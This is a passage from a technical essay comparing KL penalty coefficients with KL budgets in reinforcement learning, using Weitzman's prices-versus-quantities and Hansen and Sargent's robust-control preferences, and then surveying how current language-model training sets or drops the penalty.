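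The proof assumes a limit on each update that stays the same throughout training, so it is not an argument against limiting total drift from a fixed reference policy or limiting an ordinary cost. A limit that shrinks during training would also make late mistakes smaller.

### Prices and quotas under uncertainty

Economists have studied the choice between a charge and a limit since long before deep learning. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the classic paper, considers a regulator who can either set a price for something, such as clean air, or order a fixed quantity of it. If the regulator knows all the costs and benefits, and they have the usual convex shape, both instruments give the same result. The choice matters when the regulator has to commit before learning the producer's costs.

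Suppose the regulator expects 10 units of cleaning to be best, because at that point one more unit would bring a benefit of 10 and cost 10. The cost of a further unit rises by 1 with each unit cleaned. If each unit then turns out to cost 2 more than expected, the producer still cleans 10 units under a quota. At a price of 10, it cleans only 8, which costs 22 less than cleaning 10.

Whether the cutback is a good idea depends on the benefit lost. If the benefit of a further unit falls by 3 with each unit cleaned, the cutback loses 26, so the price does worse than the quota by 4. If it falls by only 0.25, the cutback loses 20.5, and the price does better by 1.5. Weitzman's general formula for the advantage of a price is approximately

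σ²·(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

Here σ² is the variance of the unexpected shift in marginal cost, and C″ and B″ are the slopes of marginal cost and marginal benefit. B″ is negative, so a quota is better when marginal benefit is steeper than marginal cost. Uncertainty about the benefits doesn't affect the comparison if it is independent of the uncertainty about costs.

Weitzman gives the example of a river that pollution is about to make unfit for swimming. Near that point the benefit of clean water changes abruptly, so a quota is safer than a price. A price also does badly when marginal cost is almost flat, because a small error in the price then causes a large change in quantity.

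Applying Weitzman's rule to learning agents is an inference, since he doesn't discuss them. The return an agent gives up to reduce cost corresponds to the cost of cleaning, and the harm avoided to the benefit. If each unit of cost does about the same harm and the designer is unsure how much return the task offers, a coefficient lets the agent adjust its cost to the return it finds. If harm rises sharply beyond some level, a budget is safer. It is also safer on the straight stretches of a CMDP's frontier, where a slightly wrong coefficient can send the agent to the far end of the stretch.

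On the same reading, an adaptive controller with a fixed target counts as a quota, because its coefficient changes only to keep the quantity at that target.

Weitzman also found that prices gain an advantage over individual quotas when many producers have independent costs, because producers with low costs then produce more. By analogy, one β for many prompts lets the agent use more KL on the prompts where it raises reward most. In the earlier three-prompt example, a single β gave a higher average success rate than a separate limit on each prompt at the same average KL.

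### Two ways to distrust a model

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent compared coefficients and budgets for KL divergence, which they call relative entropy. They study a decision maker who has a probability model of the world but doubts it. To be cautious, the decision maker imagines an adversary who replaces the model with a less favourable one, and judges each plan by how well it does under the replacement.

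QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty* describes two ways to limit the adversary. Under *constraint preferences*, the adversary must choose a model whose relative entropy from the original is at most η. Under *multiplier preferences*, it can choose any model but incurs a penalty of θ per nat of relative entropy. In both cases, the worst model is the original with each outcome's probability multiplied by exp(−utility/θ) and then rescaled. This is the tilting formula for a KL penalty with the sign of the reward reversed.

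For any single plan, some θ matches a given η. But the two settings can rank *different* plans differently. Suppose the utilities of two plans follow normal distributions:

| Plan | Mean utility | Standard deviation | Value at θ = 2 | Entropy used at θ = 2 | Value at η = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 7 | 1 | **6.75** | 0.125 nats | 6.5 |
| Risky | 10 | 4 | 6 | 2 nats | **8** |

At θ = 2, the adversary uses 0.125 nats of entropy against the steady plan, so for that plan the coefficient matches a budget of η = 0.125. Against the risky plan, where each nat does more damage, the same θ leads the adversary to use 16 times as much entropy. A decision maker who fixes θ at 2 therefore prefers the steady plan, while one who fixes η at 0.125 prefers the risky plan.

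Hansen and Sargent find the budget more interesting than the coefficient. In their 2016 slides, *Constraint and Multiplier Preferences*, they argue that the budget has a meaning outside the problem, because relative entropy is closely linked to how easily a statistician could tell two models apart. That gives a way to pick plausible values and a reason to hold the budget fixed when comparing plans. They see no natural way to choose the penalty coefficient θ without knowing the utility function, the plans and the original model.

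Researchers who choose an entropy budget still use the coefficient θ to do the calculations. They fix θ, solve the problem, compute the entropy of the solution, and try another θ if that entropy differs from the budget. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) explains that some equivalent versions of the problem are easier to solve and others are easier to interpret.

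Unlike a fixed θ, a budget also has to be tracked when decisions unfold over time. Hansen and colleagues record how much entropy the adversary has left at each moment, because otherwise the adversary could go back and reassign probability to events that are already over.

Hansen and Sargent constrain an imagined opponent, not a trained agent, so we can again only infer that in reinforcement learning a KL budget carries over better than a coefficient from one reward function to another. A coefficient is more convenient for finding the policy. Even a budget may need adjusting if a language model starts writing longer answers, because longer answers accumulate more KL and the same budget restricts each token more tightly.

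### What language-model training does with β

Most developers have stopped setting a target for total drift. Lambert describes a shift from the adaptive controller of Ziegler and colleagues to a small fixed β, and then, for many reasoning models, to no penalty. TRL, a widely used training library, deleted its adaptive KL controller in a rewrite. Lambert lists open-instruct, another training library, as using a fixed β of 0.05.

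He says GLM-5's developers dropped the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". He also attributes the trend to rewards from programs that check whether an answer is correct. These programs are much harder to exploit than a reward model, so staying close to the original model matters less. DeepSeek-V3.2 still kept a penalty.

Developers now worry more about a different kind of drift, between the policy that generated an answer and the policy in training. The two can differ because separate software runs them, or because the weights changed while the agent was still working. Lambert reports that his team's terminal agents showed no instability below 5 turns and increasing instability beyond 10. One remedy, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization, estimates the divergence at each token and ignores tokens where it is too large. Lambert says that methods in GLM-5 and the Kimi models serve the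 same purpose. These methods apply a threshold, so they are closer to a budget than to a penalty.

Some developers also limit the size of each update. *LoGRA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a method for training language models with less memory, predicts how much KL a proposed update would cause and rescales the update to fit a budget. Predicted KL grows with the square of the step size, so the method halves an update whose predicted KL is four times the budget. In a run of over 1,100 steps, a 27-billion-parameter model's score on held-out reasoning problems rose from 39.7% to 62.9%. This single run tested the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the KL budget contributed.

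LoGRA's rule can also enlarge an update whose predicted KL is below the budget, so it shares some of the weakness that Lazić and colleagues found in fixed limits. A cap on the enlargement and a budget that shrinks during training reduce the risk. In the main experiments, the budget fell from 0.0002 to 0.00002 nats per token. With a limit of 0.0002 nats in the slot-machine example, one misleading phase would lower a perfect agent's chance of choosing the better machine only to 99.98%.
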